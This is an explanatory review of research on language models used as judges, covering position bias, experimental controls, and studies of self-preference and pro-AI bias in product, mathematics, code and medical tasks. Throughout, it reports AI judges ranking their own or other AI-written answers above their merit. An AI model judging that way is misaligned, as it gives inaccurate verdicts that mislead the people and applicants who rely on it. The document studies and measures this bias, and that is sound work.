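# Self-Preference and Pro-AI Bias in Language Model Judgments

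## Language models as judges, and what impartiality requires of them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models are now also used to grade answers, screen job applicants and recommend purchases, and the material they judge often includes a language model's output. Since 2023, researchers have looked for two biases in these judgments. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. Pro-AI bias is a tendency to overrate artificial intelligence as a field, a career or an investment.

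In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 109 products from an e-commerce site, each with its published description. OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced each description to a list of features, and a language model then wrote a new description using only that list and the product's title. The same model or another one read both descriptions and had to recommend one product. According to the instructions, printed in their earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (2024), the model's client wanted a decision even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". Both descriptions were in fact of the same product, so the product itself gave no reason to prefer either. The models still tended to choose the AI-written description, and did so more often than human readers did.

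### How a model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between options. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice of using one its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Using the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users, they found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Model judges spread because they matched human preferences this well and were cheap. In hiring, as Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) observe in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, applicants and employers now both use models.

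The 80% figure somewhat overstates how well the judges agree with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and corrected for chance agreement using Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is how often judge and human actually agreed, and p_e is how often they would have agreed by luck alone. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. On the MT-Bench test, the judges' raw agreement with human graders ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that the human graders called a tie, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With agreement at these levels, a judge could agree with people in most cases and still be systematically biased in the rest.

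Language models judge text in two formats, scoring one item or choosing between two. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used both on news summaries. For scoring, a model rated a single summary from one to five, and the researchers averaged the five possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For comparisons, the model chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. If a model gives 0.6 to the first option and 0.2 to the second, its confidence in the first is 0.6 divided by the total of 0.8, or 75%.

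### Why both orders

Many judges favour an option because of its place in the list, a tendency known as position bias. If a judge reads the seller's description, then the model's, and picks the model's, it may prefer that text or it may favour whatever comes second. Repeating the comparison with the order reversed helps separate the two. If the judge picks the model's text both times, its preference concerns the texts. If it picks the second text both times, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, whatever the right answer is, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*.

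Language models often reverse their preference when the two options they are comparing swap places. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 did so on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%. Those models are old, but Zarei and colleagues found similar problems in four more recent ones, which compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their preference on 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could shift a judge's preference from the second summary to the first. Zarei and colleagues interpret this as judges falling back on position when they can find little difference in quality, although the pairs that flipped were hardly more alike than those that did not. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gives this interpretation some support. Its four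 judges matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time on pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, and 47–51% of the time, about chance, on pairs where it flipped.

Position bias has shrunk in most of the stronger models but has not disappeared. Norman and colleagues measured it as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons won by the option in the first slot. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, and the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which means one slot won about 69% of the time. Asking Qwen the same question again would not have exposed the bias, because its answers hardly varied between runs. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may matter. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the size of the position effect for the newer Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.094 without reasoning to 0.017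 with the maximum amount. The task matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 with Norman and colleagues, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model strongly favored the second slot on a set of summaries.

Scoring one text at a time does not entirely avoid this difficulty. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring guide as a multiple-choice question and finds that the order in which the guide lists the possible scores affects the score given, in tests across six judges and four datasets.

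Position bias also makes a judge's preference between human and AI text look weaker than it is, and swapping the order does not correct this. Laurito and colleagues illustrate the problem with a judge that automatically picks the first option in 80% of comparisons and picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten in the other 20%. Over both orders, the automatic choices split evenly between human and AI text, so the judge's 90% preference for AI text appears as 58% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9). An alternative is to count only the pairs on which the judge picks the same text in both orders, but with a judge like Llama 2 that would mean discarding nine pairs in ten.

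### Three controls

Even with both orders, a preference for AI-written text could have several innocent explanations, and researchers use three controls to rule them out.

Laurito and colleagues did not tell the judging models who wrote each description, because a model told that one was AI-written might respond to that statement rather than to the text. The models could still see the style, and the researchers make no assumption about whether they recognised AI prose as such. To study the effect of stated authorship itself, researchers can attach authorship labels, some true and some false, to the same texts.

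Researchers also need a standard of quality that does not come from the judge. When a model ranks its own answer above a rival's, it may be biased or its answer may be better, and we cannot tell which from the ranking alone. The cleanest standard is a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming. Where there is none, researchers use expert grades or try to hold the content equal, as in the product case. Equal content is hard to arrange. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% once the researchers held all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length on MT-Bench, so this effect also varies with the setting. What counts as quality also depends on what the judge is choosing. Laurito and colleagues note that an abstract's style is a sample of how the paper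 is written, and so a fair reason to choose the paper. The style of a shop listing is a much poorer guide to the goods.

The last control is a group of people who judge the same pairs, again without names. This is needed because AI-written descriptions may simply be clearer, in which case any sensible reader would choose them. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines AI–AI bias as the amount by which models' preference for AI-written text exceeds people's. If models choose AI-written text 70% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time, the bias is ten percentage points. The reasoning is that if AI prose has real signs of quality, human readers should be able to notice them too.

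That assumption can fail. Models might notice real merits that people miss, and the researchers allow that models may be "superhuman" shoppers. People might also dislike AI prose, which would widen the gap between their preferences and the models'. The original study's human group was only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, and none were actual customers. Kulveit and colleagues accept the need for larger and more varied groups. They respond to the suggestion that AI prose may simply communicate more effectively by arguing that "effective" has no clear meaning once human readers stop being the measure. If models write in a way that works best on other models, that is the risk they set out to study. Their response seems right for a shopping assistant, whose client is a person. It is less obviously right for questions with a factual answer, where a checkable answer is the better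 standard.

### The incorruptible guardian

Language models may come to judge much more than product listings. People with power over other people's goods and disputes also have their own money, relatives and positions to look after. Plato's *Republic* proposes a drastic remedy. The guardians of his ideal city were to own only necessities, live in houses open to everyone and never handle gold or silver, because private land and money would turn them from helpers of the citizens into their "enemies and masters". Plato later abolished their families too, so that no parent would know their own child and the guardians would have no property, children or kin to quarrel over. An AI delegate, meaning an AI agent with authority to decide on behalf of others, seems to meet these conditions without hardship. It has no salary, no children to favour and no obvious career to protect. If corruption works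 through such interests, people might reasonably hope to trust an AI delegate to distribute goods or settle disputes between strangers.

Plato's guardians give up private wealth and families, but they could still favour one another, since each is to regard every other guardian as a brother, sister, parent or child. Aristotle objected that such a city would split into two hostile camps. Similarly, a model with no use for money might still favour its own work or other models. That bias would harm anyone who lost a dispute because of it, whether or not it counts as self-interest.

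An impartial judge gives no weight to features that are irrelevant to the merits. John Stuart Mill's formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), similarly requires that only the considerations that ought to influence the case do influence it. The same entry discusses a more formal definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, under which an agent is impartial in a certain respect toward a certain group if and only if its actions in that respect do not depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. A claim of impartiality therefore has to specify both the group and the respect. For example, a model could be impartial between applicants of different nationalities but partial between those who wrote their own letters and those who had a model write them.

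The two definitions differ on position bias. If the order of options is random, a judge that always picks the first one is impartial between human and AI authors by Gert's test, as a coin toss would be. It fails the test of merits, because an option's place in a list has nothing to do with its merits. In *Impartiality*, Cullity (2013) instead calls deliberation impartial when the deliberator's own interests, preferences or loyalties do not unduly sway it. Applying that definition to a model requires knowing why it favors the options it does, whereas the test of merits requires only the pattern of its verdicts, which experiments can measure.

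Five kinds of partiality toward AI often pass under one name, and a model can have any of them without the others:

- Favouring one's own output. This is self-preference: the judge overrates an answer that it wrote itself, whether or not it can tell that it wrote it.
- Favouring AI-written text. The judge chooses AI-written presentations more often than people do, whichever model wrote them (AI–AI bias).
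- Favouring by authorship label. The verdict moves when the judge reads that a person or a model made the thing, even if the statement is false. It can move toward the human label as well as toward the AI one.
- Favouring AI as a field. The model overrates AI as a career, an investment or a technology, and no AI-written text need be involved (pro-AI bias).
- Favouring AI agents when sharing resources. The model gives more to another AI than to a person with the same claim. If it does so because the other is an AI like itself, this is in-group favouritism.

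A single result can fit more than one of these. When GPT-4 recommends a product whose description it wrote, the cause may be self-preference or a general preference for AI prose. To separate the two, one has to test how GPT-4 judges descriptions by other models and how other models judge GPT-4's.

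## Whether models overrate their own answers

Researchers have suspected models of overrating their own answers for as long as they have used models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues compared six models' win rates under model judges with their win rates under human judges. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher with itself as judge than with human judges, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers used a term from social psychology, "self-enhancement bias", for a model's tendency to favour its own answers, but they left open whether the models showed it because the data were limited and the differences were small.

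Some early studies counted how often a judge chose its own answers, which makes a model look biased when its answers are better than its rivals'. If a strong model chooses its own answer in 90% of comparisons with a much weaker one, its answers may actually be better in 90% or more of them.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrected for this on open-ended questions by using the verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as a proxy for the truth. Those models have their own preferences, and the researchers concede that stronger models might have been a more reliable standard.

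### Tasks with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The answers came from MATH-500, 500 mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions about facts; and MBPP+, in which a model writes short programs that must pass automatic checks. Each judge read every pair in both orders without being told which model wrote which answer. If it picked a different winner the second time, the researchers counted a tie.

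Stronger models chose their own answers more often. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a test and how often it chose its own answers was 0.80 on MATH-500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+. Stronger models were also better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was correct. In pairs with exactly one right answer, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right 97% and 95% of the time when they chose their own answer on MATH-500, and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two tests.

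These percentages can overstate how well a strong model judges, though. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and the judge votes for itself every time without reading anything. Then 95% of its votes for itself are correct. Testing whether a judge can recognise a better answer by someone else requires looking at the pairs where its own answer was wrong.

When its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the 11 models, still voted for its own 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Overall, it voted for itself only 55% and 52% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on these two tests but were more likely to favor the ones they made. Chen and colleagues call this "harmful self-preference" and suggest it reflects overconfidence.

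### Bias or a hard question?

An 86% rate of votes for one's own wrong answers could reflect poor judgment rather than self-preference. A model that failed a problem is probably a poor judge of answers to that problem. When judging, it may repeat the error it made in solving the problem, or it may guess. Either way, it could vote for a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to measure how much of the reported bias comes from this. They start by splitting the bias into parts. Take a judge that compares its own answers with a rival's, and let

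- Acc be its true win rate, the share of comparisons in which its own answer really is the better one;
- LSP ("legitimate self-preference") be the average probability that it votes for itself in those comparisons;
- ILSP ("illegitimate self-preference") be the average probability that it votes for itself in the others, where its own answer is the worse one.

ILSP is the judge's unearned self-preference. The overall rate at which the judge votes for itself is then Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP, and the bias is the amount by which this rate exceeds the true win rate:

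Bias = self-vote rate − Acc = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term measures how much the judge overrates its own answers, and the last term measures how much it underrates them.

Suppose a judge's own answer is the better one in 80% of comparisons. The judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 in those cases and 0.5 in the rest. It therefore votes for itself 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, a bias of two percentage points. The bias is small because two larger errors nearly cancel. The judge wrongly prefers its own answer in 10% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 8%.

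The overall bias can also be misleading for judges that guess at random. Such a judge picks its own answer half the time. If its answers should win 80% of comparisons, the formula gives a bias of −30 points, and the judge appears to underrate them. If they should win only 20%, the same guessing gives a bias of +30 points, and the judge appears to overrate them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned self-preference. But a judge that guesses has an unearned self-preference of 50%, so that measure needs a control as well.

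For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's, they looked for other models whose answers were also worse than the rival's. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with one of these failed answers and asked the judge to compare again. The question and the rival's answer stayed the same, but the judge no longer had an answer of its own to favour. If s(own) is the probability that the judge votes for its own failed answer and s(other) is the probability that it votes for another model's failed answer to the same question, self-preference is the average of s(own) − s(other).

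The judge in the example votes for its own worse answers 50% of the time. If it also votes for another model's equally wrong answers 45% of the time, only 5 of the 50 percentage points are self-preference, and the other 45 come from its difficulty with the question.

### What remains after the control

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier experiments with this control added, including the tests by Chen and colleagues, those in *Beyond the Surface* and the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues. The re-runs covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the original methods exceeded the control. The remaining preference was statistically significant in about half of the experiments. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or was biased against its own answers.

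The rate at which a judge votes for its own wrong answers can be misleading unless it is compared with the rate for other models' wrong answers. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong and Mistral 7B got right, Qwen voted for its own answer 99.6% of the time, but it also voted for other models' wrong answers about 95% of the time. There were very few such problems, since Mistral 7B rarely beat Qwen, but who wrote the answer made almost no difference to those votes.

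The 10% average hides a wide spread, as a selection of the results shows.

| Judge | Test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the control (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
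| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 33.5% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

On MATH-500 the average reduction was almost 99%. That average includes judges whose figures fell below zero, which count as reductions of more than 100% and offset Qwen2.5-72B, which kept more than a third of its original figure. Qwen2.5-72B's result rests on only 20 wrong answers, so I would not put much weight on its exact size. But the same model kept an excess of 19 points on MMLU and 10 points on the programming test, which makes it less likely that the MATH-500 result is a fluke.

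The control also changes which judges look worst. On the programming test, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own failed programs, but after the control it had the largest excess of all 11 judges.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how sure the judges were, using Shannon entropy, −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of a vote for the failed answer. Entropy is 1 when the judge is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. A judge's entropy on its own failed answers had a correlation of 0.85 with its entropy on other models' failed answers, so its uncertainty seems to depend far more on the question than on which model wrote the answer.

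### Is an equally wrong answer equally good?

Two answers that lose to the same rival can still differ a good deal in quality. For example, one wrong solution may go wrong only in its last line, while another goes wrong in its first. If the other models' failures are worse than the judge's own, the control makes the judge look more partial than it is, and if they are better, it hides real partiality.

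The GPT-4 result in the table may be a case of the latter. In a re-run of the experiment that made self-preference well known, GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by 23 points. Those control summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4, and may have been better. A summary also counted as "worse" only because GPT-5 had preferred the rival's version, so the losing summaries could still differ a lot in quality.

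Self-preference is also hard to measure because a model can make the same mistake when answering and when judging. Suppose a model wrongly picks C on a multiple-choice question. As a judge, it will tend to mark C as right whoever gives it. If the control answer is B, the judge's extra votes for its own C may come from the same error rather than from partiality to its own work.

Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' overall win rates closely matched those of the models that supplied the control answers (the correlation was again 0.85), so the controls were not generally much stronger or weaker. Leaving out control answers from the judge's own model family made little difference. They then tightened the matching in two separate checks. One kept only control answers that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the other kept only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy.

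They describe the results as consistent with the main analysis, which is mostly true of the effect's direction but less so of its size. Averaged over the three checkable tests, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 under either restriction. Qwen2.5-32B's stayed near 12 points when the wrong answers had to match, but dropped to 3.9, no more than its standard error, when the models had to be of similar accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's excess rose from 4.4 points to 13.5 when the wrong answers had to match. Shared mistakes therefore do not fully explain the remaining excess in the largest judges, but its size is too uncertain to quote to the nearest point.

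### Twenty judges, in both directions

Most of the models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer, on 100 open-ended requests. They looked for answers of equal quality instead of cases where the judge was wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

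Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good answers by others. A vote for its own answer counted only if the judge chose that answer in both presentation orders. The researchers subtracted a baseline from the rate of these votes. The baseline was the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when both answers came from other models.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% of pairs, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. A model's general quality did not predict the result.

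Some of these scores are less reliable than others. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero, but only because it chose almost entirely by position, picking the same answer in both orders in about 1% of pairs. To screen for this, Yang and colleagues gave each of the 20 models 100 pairs with a large difference in quality, and seven picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three fell in between.

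The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suppose. Their formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer designated once, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict after the answers swap positions. This is a sensible correction for position bias. They argue that it also removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, but such a preference cancels out within the baseline and remains in the judge's votes for its own answers. A judge that favors long answers and writes them would still appear to be self-preferring.

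The standard of equal quality is also fairly loose. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, which is twice the margin that defines a tie. Three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the models' classification of pairs 79.8% of the time, on a deliberately difficult set. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's style, then Claude's "equal" answers are slightly worse than the ones they are paired with, and Claude is right to prefer the others. The experiment cannot rule out this kind of error for Claude or for the models at the other end.

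### Accepting corrections

A judge might also overrate its own work by resisting valid corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or including a certain word. When a model's draft broke an instruction, they found a small edit that fixed the fault without breaking any of the other instructions. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family decided on the same edit in a fresh conversation.

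Over 85 drafts, four mid-tier models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes to their own drafts, and outside judges rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is in the opposite direction from self-preference, but Guey and Bougault warn that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The outside judges' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they were reading, while every model's rejection rate for fixes to its own drafts stayed near 15%. A lenient model compared with a strict outside judge would therefore appear unbiased even if it favored its own drafts.

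In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected a valid fix to its own draft, it cited a flaw in the edit. One model objected that an edit had added the required name to a limerick but ruined the rhyme scheme, which seems a fair complaint. In the remaining case, the model simply preferred its original. Stated reasons are weak evidence about causes, but these give no sign that models defended their drafts out of attachment.

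This test is narrow because judging whether a text is in capitals depends little on taste, and the other studies find most of the bias in matters of taste.

### Eight judges of medical answers

The most consistent evidence of self-preference in current models comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that practising American physicians had asked about patient care. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and then each ranked all eight answers. The judges saw the answers without names and in random order, and were told not to guess who had written them.

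The main measure is the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank its own author gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its author ranked it second, the difference is +2. Since everyone is ranking the same answer, the measure doesn't depend on how well the model writes.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest gap, 0.32 places, and both it and the other judges ranked its answers near the bottom.

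The average gap slightly overstates how far models lift their own answers, because every outside judge also lifts its own answer, which pushes the others down. If all eight lifted their own answers by the same distance, an average gap of 1.22 would mean a lift of about 1.07 places. The gap is also limited by how highly the other judges already rank a model's answers. They placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, and it ranked its own answers first almost every time, so its gap of 0.97 could hardly have been larger. Its lower figure therefore doesn't show that it is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol.

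Ansari and colleagues used two other measures, and the three often give conflicting results. One compares the score a model gives its own answer, on a five-point scale, with the scores outsiders give it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outsiders did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. This can happen because a judge that marks everything strictly may give its own answer a low score and everyone else's a lower one. The other measure is the share of competitors that a judge ranks below itself. This share depends on both the judge's bias and the quality of its answers. The two Qwen models' answers were weak, so they rarely ranked themselves ahead and would look unbiased by this measure alone.

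Giving judges explicit grading criteria does not seem to cause the bias or remove it. In the main test the judges had a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness, which might have rewarded a certain style of answer. When the researchers removed the rubric for 100 of the questions and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the average gap was 1.26 places, practically the same as before. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference in grading with rubrics, to a degree that depended on the judge.

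Hiding the models' names made little difference either. On 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues compared rankings with and without the names attached. Showing the names reduced the average gap from 1.24 places to 1.15, though it would probably have widened the gap if judges favored their own names. The preference in this study therefore comes from something in the text of the answers.

They also tested 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the physician and another model played the patient. The average gap was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Qwen 3.5 122B placed first overall when judges saw two turns and last when they saw eight, but at every length it ranked its own consultations higher than the other models did.

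The study's physician review is unfinished, so nobody can yet tell whether a model rated its own answer more accurately than the seven other models that judged it. Those models have preferences too, and their average rating is a consensus among models.

### Changing the answer or changing the judge

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they hold fixed. Roytburg and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compare one judge's ratings of different answers, which may differ in quality. Ansari and colleagues and Guey and Bougault compare ratings of the same answer by different judges, who may have different standards. For example, a physician who thinks good advice always cites its sources will cite them in her own advice and rate it higher than her colleagues do. Her higher rating is a bias only if she overvalues citations, and it may be correct if her colleagues undervalue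 them.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human annotators as a baseline. It measures how much more a judge favours answers from itself or a related model than the annotators do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The difference is positive for most pairings. In one Llama pairing it was 5.2 points (confidence interval 2.6 to 7.8), well below the large figures in uncontrolled studies.

Other recent tests found no self-preference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* compared how GPT-OSS-120b and three other models judged GPT-OSS-120b's summaries, and found that its judgments were within 1.5 points of the other models'. Only one model in that study judged its own summaries, though, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference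 in blind scoring after controlling for quality and each judge's harshness.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up this literature as showing "a real but small, heterogeneous and largely style-carried effect". The effect is clearly heterogeneous, and it is small in most of the controlled results, but "small" is hard to apply to a judge that moves its own medical answers up by three places out of a possible seven. A buyer choosing a judge should want the figure for that judge on the intended kind of task, since the average over models is a poor guide to either.

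*Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of computer code, avoids some of the problems with outside judges by having Claude and DeepSeek each choose between unlabeled programs that the two models wrote. It measures their combined self-preference as the share of problems on which Claude picks Claude's program minus the share on which DeepSeek picks Claude's program, so the result doesn't depend on a third model's judgments. The difference was about 11 points, even on problems where both programs passed the tests or both failed. When the researchers used Gemini as a neutral reference, almost all of the difference came from Claude, but Claude showed no such preference over Gemini's own programs. After the researchers removed differences in the programs' surface style, Claude's preference for its own code fell from 11.8 points to −1.1.

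## Why a model might prefer its own text

After controlling for quality, self-preference is small on average but large for some judges. Claude's preference for its own programs disappeared when their surface style was removed, so the cause probably involves how a text is written. Style could matter in at least three ways.

A model might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own, an ability researchers call self-recognition. If self-recognition causes the bias, a judge should stop preferring its own texts when it cannot identify them.

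A model might instead rate familiar text highly, whoever wrote it. It would favour its own text because that is usually familiar, and it should favour equally familiar text from other sources just as much.

The third possibility is shared training. Models from one developer, or models trained on each other's output, may have the same writing habits and judge answers by the same standards. A judge should then favour text from related models as well as its own, and the preference should be stronger for more closely related models. This explanation overlaps with familiarity, since shared training can make another model's text familiar.

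### Recognition

The best-known case for self-recognition comes from Panickssery and colleagues' study of news summaries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which of two summaries was better and, in a separate prompt, which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified any summary as its own.

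The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both models passed 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise them.

A change in preference after changing a model's recognition is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between the two in unmodified models. Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had justified the preference by improving the models' summaries, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning. To test whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, they also trained models to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, or to answer at random. Recognition and preference had the same linear relationship in these models.

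In that last result, recognition and preference might have moved together because the two questions measured nearly the same thing. Both asked the model to choose between the same two summaries. If a model answers "which did you write?" by picking the summary it thinks is better, the two measures will agree perfectly even if it doesn't recognise its own text. Training a model to pick its own summary might also teach it to pick that summary whatever the question. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial, and say that confirming the causal claim would take tools for tracing a model's inner workings that did not yet exist. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference over about 6,700 judgments in which self-preference could do harm, but the two measures may overlap there too.

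There is good reason to think models confuse the two questions. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks ask customers. Each of ten models wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that gave away a model's name.

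No model consistently recognised its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, so both usually chose Claude's. Weaker models generally attributed stronger models' answers to themselves. The pattern stayed much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written. The researchers conclude that the models were looking for the "best" answer, regardless of who wrote it. Accuracy exceeded 90% on a few questions, often because a model had a telltale opening phrase, refusal or format.

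Newer models did no better in a harder test. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones. Each model had written a tenth of them. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% they could have scored by always answering no. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Reasoning was available for four of the models, and it often linked good writing to a few leading developers.

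Bai and colleagues infer that recognition is not the main cause of self-preference. Their test may be too demanding to settle this, because it requires a model to identify its own name and claim authorship of a text. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" had to be a fake name because no such model had been released. It also reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea, so it leaned towards answering no. A model could fail the test for reasons like these and still respond differently to its own writing.

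In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models were less uncertain about what came next, as measured by entropy, when they read their own text than when they read another model's. This held even when every model wrote and read in the character of a pirate or a scientist. The study attributes the difference both to how likely the model finds the text and to how heavily such text featured in its training. This is close to what the familiarity explanation would predict. It could also be called a form of recognition, though it doesn't require the model to judge who wrote the text.

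*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another way a model could recognize its own text. Its experiments indicate that models can tell intended from unintended output by checking the text against traces of their earlier intentions. That might help a model reviewing its own draft in the same conversation, but it would not obviously help a judge reading an unsigned answer in a fresh prompt, where there are no earlier intentions to check the text against.

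### Familiarity

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which says how unexpected a text is to a particular model. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to each next word (strictly, to each token, a word or piece of a word). For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

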